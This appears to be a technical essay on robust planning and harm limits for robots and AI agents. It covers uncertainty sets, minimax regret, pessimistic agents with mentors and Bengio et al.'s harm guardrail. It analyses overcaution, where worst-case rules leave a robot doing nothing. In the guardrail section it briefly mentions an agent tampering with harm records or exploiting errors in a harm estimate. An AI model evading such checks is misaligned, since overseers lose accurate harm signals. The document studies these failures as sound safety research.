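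Suilen and colleagues distinguish two degrees of rectangularity, using an example with three unknown probabilities. If all three vary independently, the set is rectangular across states and actions. If one action's probability is always twice that of another action in the same state, the set is rectangular only across states. If a probability in a different state depends on these as well, the set isn't rectangular at all.

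The two degrees lead to different behaviour when a robot and a person meet in a corridor. The person will keep to one side, and the robot has to choose a side too. If the set is rectangular across actions, the worst case puts the person on whichever side the robot chooses, so the robot always expects to be blocked. If it is rectangular only across states, the person's side is the same whatever the robot does, so the robot can choose at random and get past half the time. This assumes that the person doesn't react to the robot's latest move. Suilen and colleagues say researchers often leave that assumption unstated.

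Julien Grand-Clément's lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which have the same title as the survey, include a small process with this structure. Grand-Clément also points out that designers who use random choices may struggle to explain to practitioners why a random number generator makes part of the decision.

### One person and two doors

A person's goal usually matters in more than one place, so the sets of models that describe people are rarely rectangular. Suppose a delivery route earns 7 units and blocks door 1 and then door 2. One person in the building needs one of the two doors, but the robot doesn't know which. Blocking the door they need harms them by 5 units. The worst harm is 5, so with λ = 1 the route scores 7 − 5 = 2, which is better than doing nothing.

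The robust Bellman equation gives a different answer. It works backwards from door 2, where the worst case is a person who needs door 2, for a harm of 5. At door 1, the worst case is a person who needs door 1, which adds another 5. The total harm is 10, so the route scores −3 and the robot stays put. It rejects the route because of a person who needs both doors, but its model set contains no such person. The same mistake made the path across lava and ice look worse than it was under either candidate reward.

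This mistake never understates the worst-case harm, because giving the adversary (the imagined opponent that picks the worst model) more freedom cannot lower it. Any plan that passes the test is therefore at least as good as its score. But the overestimate can grow with the length of the route. With ten doors, the step-by-step figure is 50, while a person who needs one door still loses only 5.

The figure of 10 for two doors would be right if a different person might be behind each door. Rectangularity describes many unrelated people, each with the worst-case goal, better than it describes one person whose goal stays the same.

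Minimax regret is less sensitive to this problem, because the rectangular set also includes a person who needs neither door. Staying put gives up 7 units if the person needs neither door, while taking the route is 3 units worse than staying put if the person needs both. The minimax-regret robot therefore takes the route, although it calculates a maximum regret of 3 when the true maximum is zero. With three doors, it makes the same mistake as the worst-case robot.

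| Doors blocked | Harm to a person who needs one door | Harm counted step by step | Worst-case penalty, rectangular set | Minimax regret, rectangular set (no drawing of lots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | takes the route | takes the route |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | stays put | takes the route |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | stays put | stays put |

With the real model set, both rules would take the route in every row.

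### Why one consistent model is hard to plan for

The obvious remedy is to hold each model fixed for the whole route and then find the worst one. This is easy if the policy is already chosen and the list of models is short. The thirteen models of one person described earlier require thirteen ordinary calculations. Larger sets can be much harder. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) note in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* that evaluating a policy over a non-rectangular set is NP-hard in general, even approximately. This means no known method is fast on every large case.

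Finding the best policy is hard even with a short list, because the robot can no longer consider each state separately. Suppose that at each door the robot earns 4 units if it blocks the door and 1 if it goes round. As before, one person needs one of the doors, and loses 5 units if the robot blocks it.

| Door 1 | Door 2 | Score if the person needs door 1 | Score if the person needs door 2 | Lowest score |
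|---|---|---|---|---|
| go round | go round | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| block | go round | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| go round | block | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| block | block | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Blocking both doors is best. But a planner that starts by going round both, and then reconsiders one door at a time, will never find this policy, because changing the choice at either door alone lowers the worst score from 2 to 0. Solving the robust Bellman equation also gives the policy of going round both doors. With two doors a computer can try all four combinations, but with 100 states it would again have to try the 10⁶⁰ policies.

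With a consistent model, the robot can also benefit from remembering what it has seen. Suppose it passes someone in the lobby walking towards either the left or the right door. Later it has to block one of these doors, which earns 4 units but harms the person by 5 if they need that door. A policy that considers only the robot's present position scores −1 in the worst case, or 1.5 if it picks a door at random. A policy that remembers which way the person was walking scores 4. If the set is rectangular, remembering doesn't help, because in the worst case the person wants one door in the lobby and the other a minute later.

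Grand-Clément warns that policies with memory must, in the worst case, track everything that has happened, which makes them difficult to store and deploy. A designer could include the useful part of the memory in the state, for example by recording "the person went left". However, Rigter and colleagues note that representing coupled uncertainty this way greatly increases the number of states, even with a modest number of models.

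### Sets with limited coupling

Grand-Clément's notes describe rectangularity as in a certain sense the minimal assumption under which planning one state at a time works. They also cover several special sets that break this assumption in a controlled way. One, called "lightning does not strike twice", limits the number of states at which the adversary can depart from the expected probabilities.

In the two-door example, a limit of one departure gives the right answer. The expected case is that nobody needs the door, and the state records whether the adversary has used its departure. At door 2, the worst harm is 5 if the departure is still available and 0 if it isn't. At door 1, the adversary can do 5 units of harm there or at door 2, but not both, so the worst total is 5 and the robot takes the route. The calculation needs at most twice as many states as before. But a limit on the number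 of departures can't represent every goal. A person with a pushchair might need doors 1, 4 and 7, while a courier needs doors 2, 5 and 8.

Kumar and colleagues study sets that limit the total error in the transition probabilities across all states. Such a set is a combination of infinitely many rectangular sets, and one can think of each as one way to divide the permitted error among the states. They use this structure to develop what they describe as the first algorithms for evaluating a policy over non-rectangular sets, and they report that their approach significantly outperforms brute-force methods.

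This kind of set would suit a robot that predicts people's movements fairly well but doesn't know where its predictions are wrong. It is less suitable when the robot is unsure which of several goals a person has, because two possible goals give two separate transition functions, and an error limit wide enough to include both will also include many patterns of behaviour that fit neither.

### Splitting regret into steps

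Regret compares whole plans, so it is not obvious how to calculate it one step at a time. Rigter and colleagues found a way to split it up. They work with costs instead of rewards, and define the gap of an action as

gap(s, a) = [cost of a + average of V*(s′)] − V*(s)

where V*(s) is the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from state s. The gap is the extra cost of taking action a now and acting perfectly afterwards. The regret of a policy then satisfies the *regret Bellman equation*:

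regret(s) = average, over the policy's actions a, of [gap(s, a) + average of regret(s′)]

Suppose the quickest trip takes 10 minutes. The robot's first move takes 4 minutes and leaves it at least 8 minutes from the goal, so the gap is 4 + 8 − 10 = 2 minutes. Its second move takes 5 minutes and leaves it at least 4 minutes away, so the gap is 5 + 4 − 8 = 1 minute. If it then takes the quickest route, the trip lasts 13 minutes, and its regret of 3 minutes is the sum of the two gaps.

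Robust value iteration can look for a policy with a low maximum regret by using gaps in place of ordinary costs. Rigter and colleagues claimed that this gives the exact answer for rectangular sets. Rigter withdrew the claim in a doctoral thesis that reprints the paper, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). Each gap compares the robot's action with the best plan under the model that applies at that step, but the adversary can switch to another model for later steps.

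A small example shows how this goes wrong. A robot can take a long road at a cost of 5 or enter a courtyard for free. It can leave the courtyard by a ramp, at a cost of 6, or by a gate, which costs nothing if it is open and 10 if it is locked. Suppose the robot enters the courtyard and takes the ramp, for a total cost of 6. If the gate is open, its regret is 6, because the gate would have cost nothing. If the gate is locked, its regret is 1, because the long road would have cost 5. The maximum regret is therefore 6.

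The step-by-step method gives 7, the sum of a gap of 1 when the robot enters the courtyard and a gap of 6 when it takes the ramp. The worst case is a locked gate at the first step and an open gate at the second, so the method treats the gate as both locked and open. This happens even though the set is rectangular, since only one action at one place has an uncertain cost.

Rigter cites a proof by Petrik and colleagues that finding the maximum regret of a policy is NP-hard even for rectangular sets, and concludes that an exact method is unlikely to scale. So although rectangularity makes the worst-case penalty practical to compute over many steps, it doesn't do the same for minimax regret.

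### One model for several steps

From the start, Rigter and colleagues offered an approximation for coupled uncertainty. The robot commits to an *option*, a policy it follows for n steps, and the adversary then picks one model for all n steps. After those steps, the robot picks another option and the adversary can change the model. With n = 1, the adversary can switch models at every step. As n grows, the method approaches a single consistent model.

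The same idea would reduce the overcounting of harm at doors. Suppose a route blocks ten doors, one per step, and the person needs one of them. The step-by-step method counts 50 units of harm, when the true figure is 5. Holding the model fixed for two doors at a time reduces the count to 25, and holding it fixed for five doors at a time reduces it to 10. The count falls to 5 only when one model covers all ten doors.

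Rigter and colleagues prove that, for coupled uncertainty, their method never underestimates a policy's maximum regret. They also prove that multiplying n by a whole number never raises the lowest estimate the method can reach. Going from n = 2 to n = 4 therefore can't raise that estimate, but the proof doesn't cover going from 2 to 3. The correction in the thesis doesn't affect these results.

They also derive a limit on how far the step-by-step method can overestimate regret, but it is very loose. Suppose a trip has 20 steps that each cost at most 1 unit, and switching models can shift a tenth of the probability from some next states to others. One term of the limit alone allows an error of 80 units, although the whole trip costs at most 20.

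Computation time rises quickly with n. To find each option, the computer solves an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The size of this problem grows in proportion to n · kⁿ, where k is the number of states that can follow an action, and the solution time can grow exponentially with the size. With k = 3, n · kⁿ is 3 for n = 1, 81 for n = 3 and 1,215 for n = 5. Enlarging the map increases computation time less, because the computer solves a separate problem for each state. To save time, the researchers let each option depend only on the current state and the number of steps taken so far, not on everything the robot has seen.

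### Tests on patients, swamps and ocean currents

None of Rigter and colleagues' three test problems contains a bystander. In one, a doctor chooses one of three treatments each day for a patient whose response is uncertain, and the cost depends on the patient's health on the last day. In another, a rescue robot crosses a grid and has only a rough map of the swamps and obstacles. For each of these two problems, the model set contained 15 possible versions of the patient or the map.

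The third problem is the most like uncertainty about a person's goal. An underwater glider has to cross part of the Norwegian Sea at an unknown time between 6 am and 6 pm. The model set contains 12 hourly forecasts of the ocean currents on 1 May 2020. The time of day determines the current everywhere on the map, just as a person's goal determines which doors they need throughout a building. A step-by-step adversary could combine the morning current in one place with the afternoon current in the next.

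Rigter and colleagues scored each method by its maximum regret and left out any that took more than 600 seconds on average. Their method generally did better than the alternatives, including standard robust planning, and improved significantly as n grew. Standard robust planning minimises worst-case cost rather than regret, so these tests don't show which method would better limit harm.

The strongest competing method was an older one that holds one model fixed throughout but finds only policies without memory. It failed to solve the medical problem within the time limit. In the other two problems, options did better than this method once n was large enough, even though options let the adversary change models. Rigter and colleagues attribute this to the memory, though limited, that options provide. Randomized options did better than deterministic ones for the same n, but took so much longer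 to compute that the researchers recommend deterministic options with a larger n.

Another competing method measured regret by comparing an action's immediate cost with the lowest immediate cost available in that state. It did poorly in all three problems. By this measure, a first step with the lowest immediate cost has zero regret even if it leads to a dead end.

The researchers then tested the policies on 100 new models. Their method again did well on the patient and rescue robot problems. For the glider, the methods' results overlapped more, though larger values of n still tended to do best. The new models came from the same random process as the originals or, for the glider, from blending the hourly forecasts and adding a little noise, so they were not very different from the models used for planning.

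To save time, the researchers removed every action that was not part of the best policy under at least one model. They found that this did little harm in their three problems, but it could be a serious mistake for a robot near people. In the bicycle example with λ = 1, this shortcut would remove the detour because it isn't best under either model, even though minimax regret selects it. Even if the robot chose randomly between moving the bicycle and doing nothing, its maximum regret would be about 5.5, compared with 4 for the detour.

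## What the worst-case guarantee covers

However a planner finds it, the plan with the best worst-case score comes with a limit on harm. Doing nothing earns no task reward and does no harm under any model, so it scores 0. The robot never chooses a plan that scores lower than that, so its chosen plan π satisfies

R(π) − λ · (largest harm over the set) ≥ 0

which rearranges to

largest harm over the set ≤ R(π) / λ

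If doing nothing earns some reward of its own, the limit uses the plan's gain over that amount.

At λ = 0.5, the delivery robot takes the detour, which earns 6 units of reward. The limit on harm is therefore 12, and the detour's largest harm under Models 1 and 2 is 7. At λ = 0.2, the robot moves the bicycle, which earns 10 units. The limit is therefore 50, and the largest harm is 22.

The limit grows with the task reward. If the parcel contained medicine and the designer valued its delivery at 1,000 units, λ = 0.5 would allow the robot to do up to 2,000 units of harm. The limit also applies to expected harm on a single trip. An expected loss of 7 units could be a 1% chance of losing 700, and a robot that takes the same detour on 100 mornings could do 700 units of harm to the same person in total. A designer who wants an absolute ceiling on harm has to add it as a separate rule.

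The inequality concerns models. To turn it into a limit on what happens to a real person, a designer needs four premises:

1. The real bystander is one of the models in the set.
2. The planner finds the true worst case over the set.
3. The harm function captures what matters to the bystander.
4. The baseline is an acceptable standard of comparison.

### A bystander who nearly fits a model

No model matches a real person exactly, but a near match is enough for a slightly weaker limit. Suppose some model m in the set gives values within ε of the real person's values for every plan, including doing nothing. Harm is the difference between two values, and each of them can be wrong by ε, so

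V(baseline, real person) − V(π, real person) ≤ V(baseline, m) − V(π, m) + 2ε

It follows that the harm to the real person exceeds the largest harm over the set by at most 2ε.

For example, suppose ε is 3 and, under Model 2, the person's situation is worth 20 if the robot stays put and 13 if it takes the detour. The real values could be 23 and 10, which would make the harm from the detour 13 instead of 7. If the real values were 23 and 16, the harm would still be 7, because equal errors cancel out.

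A designer can allow for this error by adding 2ε to the harm of every plan except doing nothing. At λ = 0.5 and ε = 3, this lowers the detour's worst-case score from 2.5 to −0.5, so the robot does nothing. The robot still makes the delivery if ε is below 2.5.

A small error in predicting events can make ε very large. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 per step, the discount factor is 0.99, and a model predicts that the person will earn 1 at every step, for a total value of 100. If she has a 1% chance per step of an accident that leaves her earning −1 from then on, her true value is about 0.5, so an error of one percentage point per step makes ε almost 100.

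### A bystander missing from the set

If no model in the set comes close to the real person, the penalty gives no limit on the harm to that person. Suppose the designer left out Model 3, in which a wheelchair user needs the ramp that the detour crosses. At λ = 0.5 the robot takes the detour and causes him 15 units of harm, more than the supposed limit of 12. It would do the same if he stood to lose 1,500 units, because none of its calculations depend on him. Bounds on everyone's values would cap his loss, but the cap would be the same for a robot with no penalty.

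The penalty can even make things worse for people it leaves out. With no penalty, the robot would have moved the bicycle, which doesn't harm the wheelchair user. The robot crosses the ramp only because the set includes the bicycle's owner. More generally, a robot that tries to avoid harming the people in its set may shift the harm onto people outside it.

Two 2026 papers on causal reasoning treat the risk of leaving out the true model as a probability. In *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?*, a planner keeps several causal graphs, which are diagrams of what affects what, and acts only if the action is beneficial under all of them. If the planner knows the benefits under each graph, it can do harm only when the true graph is missing, so the probability that it acts and does harm is no higher than the probability that the true graph is missing.

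*CIVeX* (2026) applies a similar rule to language-model agents that estimate benefits from data. If the test under the true graph lets a harmful action through at most 5% of the time, requiring the action to pass under every graph also lets it through at most 5% of the time, however many graphs there are. Likewise, adding bystander models to the set may make the robot act less often, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee. If passing under any one of thirteen models were enough, each test would need a much stricter limit, about 0.4%, to give the same 5% guarantee.

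Both papers point out that these limits apply to the chance that a robot acts and does harm, not to the share of its actions that do harm. If a robot acts on 5% of mornings, a 5% limit allows all of its actions to do harm. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. A robot that harms somebody on 1% of its trips has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trips without harming anyone.

### Missing the worst case

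The limit still holds if the planner overestimates the harm, as the step-by-step method did with the doors, but it can fail if the planner underestimates the worst harm. This can happen when the set of models is too large to search completely. If a plan is very harmful under one model in a hundred, a random sample of 50 models will miss every such model about 61% of the time.

Comparing many plans makes this worse. Suppose the robot considers 100 plans, and the search has a 5% chance of missing the worst harm for each one. On average, five plans will look safer than they are. The robot is more likely to choose one of these five than an equally rewarding plan whose harm it has estimated correctly. If a designer can show that the search never underestimates harm by more than 4 units, the limit rises by only 4, but designers can't show this for many practical search methods.

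### Harm that the measure leaves out

Suppose every model in the set measures harm only by whether the owner gets to work on time. If the robot drags the bicycle aside, scratches the frame and returns it before eight o'clock, it does no harm under any model. A larger set won't help if all its models leave out damage to the bicycle.

The baseline can also miss harm. Suppose two companies' robots use the same street, and if either robot left the bicycle alone, the other would move it. Compared with its own inaction, neither robot does any harm by moving the bicycle, yet the owner loses 22 units. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that raises the same problem.

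*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* distinguishes two accounts of harm that disagree about such cases. On the counterfactual account, a decision harms someone only if they would have been better off without it, while on the causal account it harms them if it causes their loss. The penalty measures harm relative to inaction, which follows the counterfactual account, so the limit allows the robot to cause a loss that would have happened anyway. The penalty also ignores any harm that inaction causes.

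### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

An agent can get some protection against harms that nobody has listed. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that assigns a probability to each of many world-models and updates these probabilities as it gains experience. Each world-model predicts the agent's observations and rewards after any course of action.

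At each step, the agent keeps the most probable world-models, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. If five models have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1%, an agent with β = 0.9 plans for the worst of the first three, and an agent with β = 0.98 plans for the worst of the first four.

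Such an agent has little reason to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, a person or trusted program that can choose an action in its place. The agent lets the mentor act when its own worst-case reward is zero, or when the mentor would do better by more than a random margin, according to a random draw from the agent's beliefs about the world and the mentor.

Their main safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. The probability that the agent will ever cause such an event for the first time by its own choice is at most

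(1 − β) / (c · w)

Here w is the probability that the agent initially assigns to the true world-model, and c measures how w compares with the probability of a "disaster copy", a model identical to the true one except that all reward stops forever once the event happens.

The proof relies on the two models making the same predictions until the event happens, so no experience before then can make the copy less probable relative to the true model. As long as the agent includes the copy in its planning, any action that causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent does something else or asks its mentor. The theorem can fail only if the true model's probability drops so far that the agent discards the copy. This is unlikely, because the chance that a true model's probability ever falls to a tenth of its initial value is at most one in ten.

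The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose the true model starts with a probability of 1% and the disaster copy is a thousand times less probable. To keep the risk of causing the event below 1%, β has to be at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act first for a while, which could make the true model much more probable. If its probability reached 50%, a β of 0.999995 would be enough.

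The theorem also needs several assumptions:

- The agent's set contains the true world-model and the mentor's policy.
- A program can recognise the event within a given computing budget.
- Real rewards always stay above some positive minimum.

The event is ruled out altogether only if the mentor also never causes it. A designer can make the set of world-models large enough that it almost certainly contains the true one, but the agent's calculations then become intractable. Cohen and Hutter ran no experiments. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor from whatever situation it has reached, and that the probability of asking for help falls towards zero, but they give no limit on how long this takes.

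A cautious agent can still outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½. For any value of β, the agent takes the better action more than half the time in the long run.

The theorem can help protect bystanders without anyone having to describe the bystanders' goals. An event can be any recognisable pattern in the agent's actions and observations, such as stopping on a wheelchair ramp. If the mentor never stops on ramps, the agent probably won't either, even if no designer thought of wheelchair users. But once a courier acting as the mentor has stopped on a ramp and the rewards have continued, this experience rules out the disaster copy, and the theorem no longer protects against stopping on ramps in general. Couriers often get in people's way, so the guarantee suits rare disasters better than everyday harm.

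Cohen and Hutter's performance result also ignores damage the agent has already done. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent that has ruined its prospects counts as successful by this kind of standard, because every later action is equally bad. They instead compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. They prove that the average shortfall and the rate of asking for help both fall to zero over time, even when some mistakes are irreversible.

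Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones, instead of assuming a set of world-models that includes the true one. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, their limit on the total shortfall over T steps grows like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Halving the average shortfall that this limit allows takes 64 times as many steps if n is 2, and about four million times as many if n is 10.

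The agent in *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) has no mentor, but it starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations, and it can abstain in unfamiliar ones. The guarantee again weakens rapidly as n grows, so it is most useful for simple environments. A busy street would probably take far more than ten numbers to describe.

### A guardrail that uses the most cautious plausible theory

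Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a guardrail, a check that blocks an action if the probability of harm is too high. They compare the problem to consulting a committee in which one member has the correct theory of the world, but nobody knows who. If the committee averages its estimates of the risk, the other members can pull the average below the correct estimate, but the highest estimate can't be lower than the correct one.

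The guardrail gives each theory a probability and updates it with experience. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its estimate for an action is the highest probability of harm under any theory it has kept. If α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is never lower than the true probability of harm for any action.

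Bengio and colleagues also prove a result for independent observations from an unchanging source. They multiply each theory's probability by the probability of harm under that theory, then select the theory with the largest product. After enough observations, the probability of harm under the selected theory is at least as high as the true probability, but the result doesn't specify how many observations are enough.

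Harm is a yes-or-no event in both results, and the guardrail compares its probability with a fixed threshold. A larger task reward therefore doesn't allow more harm under the guardrail, although it does under the worst-case penalty.

The researchers tested the guardrail on a simulated agent that could choose among ten actions with unknown average rewards. Each action had ten on-or-off features, and its average reward depended on those features and a hidden list of ten on-or-off weights, so there were 1,024 possible lists. Episodes lasted up to 25 steps, but if a reward exceeded a certain level, the machine "exploded" and the episode ended.

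Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that averaged over the theories, sometimes doing better on both reward and explosions and sometimes worse on both.

The theorem covers only small values of α, which make the guardrail more cautious. Each list of weights started with a probability of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, and above about 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. In the experiment, a guardrail with a large α overestimated harm more often than the theorem requires, but mainly for the less dangerous actions. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

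Even a perfect estimate of each action's risk doesn't limit the total risk unless the threshold is low enough. A guardrail that used the true theory still allowed many explosions when it accepted risks of up to 10% per action. If each of 25 actions has a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is about 93%. To keep that chance below 5%, each action's risk would have to be about 0.2% or less.

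### Learning about bystanders from data

Both guardrail theorems assume that the true theory starts with a probability above zero. Bengio and colleagues illustrate what can happen otherwise with a fair coin and an observer who considers only two theories, that the coin is biased toward heads or that it is biased toward tails. The observer's beliefs swing forever between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

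The same could happen with a cyclist who chooses between the railing and the rack at random. Suppose the robot has one model in which she uses the railing 90% of the time and another in which she uses the rack 90% of the time. If it has seen her use the railing three more times than the rack, the odds are 729 to 1 in favour of the first model. A guardrail with α = 0.01 would then drop the second model and ignore any harm that only that model predicts. A robot with a fixed set would keep both models.

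When opposite goals lead to the same behaviour, watching the person never changes the relative probability of the two models. If both start out equally probable, the guardrail keeps both as long as it keeps either, so its estimate of harm can remain cautious enough. The result for independent observations doesn't apply here because it requires different theories to make different predictions.

Records of harm can also mislead the robot. Suppose one theory says that moving a bicycle harms its owner, while another says that harm occurs only if somebody complains. The theories agree as long as every harmed owner complains. If an owner doesn't complain, the silence counts as evidence for the second theory. Bengio and colleagues show that, if α is small enough, the guardrail probably keeps both theories until the records first fail, so it could still block an agent's first attempt to tamper with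 the records. With bystanders, the records may be incomplete from the start, because an owner who finds a bicycle gone may not know that a robot moved it.

Bengio and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to limit overcaution, how to search efficiently for the most cautious plausible theory, and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit mistakes in the estimate of harm. The last problem is a version of the problem with comparing 100 plans.

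Later work develops the guardrail as part of a proposed system called Scientist AI, which is meant to predict events without pursuing goals of its own. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the guardrail could reject an action even if only some plausible interpretations of a safety rule make it dangerous.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) analyses the part of the system that makes the predictions. Its guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it abstains. Here too, the permitted increase in the probability of harm depends on the baseline. If an answer may double the odds, the probability can rise from 1% to about 2%, or from 50% to about 67%.

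The worst-case guarantee is a proof that, under certain assumptions about training, the process is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically underestimates harm in a way that leads to disaster. The proof measures harm by the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign given the training data, and these may differ from the real probabilities. It does not establish whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards, and it excludes harm from mistakes caused by a lack of data. If the data contain nothing about people who need the ramp, the harm the detour does to a wheelchair user could result from such a mistake.

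## When the worst case forbids every useful action

A delivery robot that never leaves its depot meets every limit on harm described so far, and a designer who keeps adding bystander models can end up with such a robot.

### Opposed goals

The clearest case is a set that contains a goal and its exact opposite. Let v measure how well things turn out for a bystander, with v = 0 if the robot does nothing. One model in the set has the goal v and another has the goal −v. (Watching the person may not rule out either one, because opposite goals can lead to the same behaviour.) Suppose a plan changes the expected value of v by x:

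- If x is above 0, a person with the goal −v loses x.
- If x is below 0, a person with the goal v loses the same amount.

Either way, the plan does |x| units of harm under one of the two models. A rule that allows no loss therefore permits only plans with x = 0.

If the set contains such a pair for every event the robot could make more or less likely, the robot can't change the probability of anything. It can't deliver a parcel, for example, because one model describes a person whose only goal is for the parcel not to be on the doorstep.

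The rule also permits some harmful gambles. Suppose the robot tosses a coin and then either raises v by 5 or lowers it by 5. The rule permits this because the expected value of v stays at 0, even though the person will lose 5 units half the time whichever goal they have. Applying the floor at zero to each outcome before averaging, as Richens and colleagues do, fixes this. The plan then does 2.5 units of expected harm under both models, so the rule forbids it.

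A penalty weight makes the rule less strict, because the robot can act if its task reward exceeds λ|x|. But this doesn't help much if the set of reward functions is very wide. If it contains every reward function within the bounds used earlier, moving the bicycle and taking the detour both have a worst-case harm of nearly 200 units. The penalty is then about 200λ for both, so it no longer separates the careful plan from the careless one. With λ above 0.05 the robot does nothing, and with λ below 0.05 it moves the bicycle, because that plan has the higher task reward.

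A cap on how much people lose through their mistakes would leave only weak opposites in the set. For example, a plan that might help someone by 10 units might then hurt them by at most 2. A rule that allows no loss would still forbid this plan, but the worst-case penalty would permit it if the task reward exceeds 2λ.

Minimax regret treats opposed goals differently from a worst-case penalty. Suppose the robot has no separate task, its score is either v or −v, and its plans can move v from 0 to anywhere between −2 and 10. If it moves v to x, its regret under the goal v is 10 − x. Under the goal −v, the best plan would have moved v to −2, so the regret is x + 2. The larger of the two regrets is smallest at x = 4, where both are 6, so the robot moves v to 4. A person with the goal −v is then 4 units worse off than if the robot had done nothing.

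The robot always picks the midpoint of the range it can reach. If its plans could move v up to 100, it would move v to 49, and a person with the goal −v would lose 49 units. So a more capable robot can do more harm to someone whose goal it gets wrong, even if it is no more certain about the goal.

This example counts gains to the bystander as well as losses. If only losses count, minimax regret also leaves v at 0 when there is no task reward, but it can still move v when there is one. Suppose the robot earns 1 unit for each unit by which it raises v, and λ = 2. The worst-case robot does nothing, because each unit of reward might bring a penalty of 2. The minimax-regret robot moves v to 5, where its regret is 5 under both models. If the person's goal is −v, the penalty is then 10. This equals the limit derived earlier for minimax regret, which is the task reward (5) plus the maximum regret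 (5).

### One more person in the street

Exact opposites are an extreme case, but a few ordinary models can also stop the robot. In the example of the street with the bicycle, suppose there is no wheelchair user, but someone may be asleep beside the detour. The robot's noise on the detour would do them 14 units of harm, while moving the bicycle wouldn't disturb them. With λ = 1, the regrets are as follows.

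| Plan | Regret if the street is empty | Regret if the owner needs the bicycle | Regret if someone is asleep by the detour | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: do nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A: move the bicycle | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| B: take the detour | 4 | 1 | 18 | 18 |

Minimax regret selected the detour when there was no possibility of a sleeper. With that possibility included, the detour has the largest regret of the three actions, because it scores −8 if the sleeper is there, whereas moving the bicycle would have scored 10. Minimax regret now selects inaction, as the worst-case penalty does.

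A lower λ gets the robot moving again, but it doesn't bring back the detour.

| Rule (no drawing of lots) | Moves the bicycle | Takes the detour | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case penalty | λ below 0.45 | never | λ above 0.45 |
| Minimax regret | λ below 0.91 | never | λ above 0.91 |

For the worst-case penalty, the switch comes at λ = 5/11, where the 10 units of reward for moving the bicycle equal the penalty for 22 units of harm. The new model can also leave the bicycle's owner worse off. At λ = 0.4, the worst-case robot used to take the detour, which does the owner 7 units of harm. With the sleeper in the set, it moves the bicycle, which does the owner 22 units of harm.

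Choosing between actions at random restores some intermediate options. For λ between 0.27 and about 0.66, the worst-case robot does best to take the detour about three-quarters of the time and move the bicycle otherwise. At λ = 1, the minimax-regret robot does nothing with probability 6/11 and moves the bicycle with probability 5/11, for a maximum regret of about 5.5. The owner's expected harm is 10 units, the same as under the robot's best mix before the set included the sleeper, but the expected task reward falls from 6.8 to about 4.5.

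In this example, adding models can only move both rules toward doing nothing. Under the worst-case penalty, doing nothing always scores 0, while a new model can only raise the largest harm of the other plans. Under minimax regret, doing nothing has a regret of 10 if the street is empty, and no other model can raise its largest regret because no plan earns more than 10. The largest regrets of the other plans can only rise, and once they are all above 10, the robot does nothing.

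A minimax-regret robot that can choose at random between acting and doing nothing never stops acting completely. Suppose its only useful plan earns 10 units and might do h units of harm, where h is more than 10 and λ = 1. The robot minimizes its maximum regret by carrying out the plan with probability 10/h. If h is 200, it acts one time in twenty. This keeps expected harm to at most 10 units, but a bystander could still lose 200, and the policy would be hard to explain to that person.

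### Neutral, safe and useful

The problem is older than penalties over sets of models. In Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, one requirement is that a measure of side effects must not raise so many false alarms that no strategy counts as low-impact. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, went further in online discussions from 2018 onwards. He argued that an impact penalty can hardly have all three of these properties:

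- It doesn't depend on human values.
- It prevents every catastrophic plan.
- It leaves the AI system able to do something useful.

Shah noted that a penalty can easily be neutral and safe if the agent doesn't also have to be useful. If a plan can earn at most 1 unit of reward, a flat penalty of 1.01 on everything except inaction is both, but the agent never acts. The worst-case penalty over all bounded reward functions has much the same effect.

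The opposed-goals argument proves a narrow version of Shah's claim. Suppose a set of goals is neutral, meaning that it includes the opposite of each goal in it. A rule that allows no loss under any of these goals then forbids any plan that changes what the goals are about. To make the rule useful, somebody has to remove one goal from each pair, which requires a judgement about what people want. The argument doesn't cover other kinds of penalties, such as those that average over a few random goals. Shah said he had not proved the general claim, and he treated it as a challenge that any new proposal should answer.

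Alexander Turner, who was then developing AUP, replied that similar claims of impossibility had held the field back before. He thought designers could loosen his penalty without making it unsafe, and said that nobody had yet found a goal that the penalty would prevent an agent from pursuing in some low-impact way. Shah tentatively suggested the goal of designing a robot to care for the elderly. They also discussed how people's approval could affect the penalty indirectly. If people dislike an action, they are more likely to switch the agent off, which changes what the agent can achieve and so raises the penalty. Shah answered that the more a method relies on this effect, the less neutral it is.

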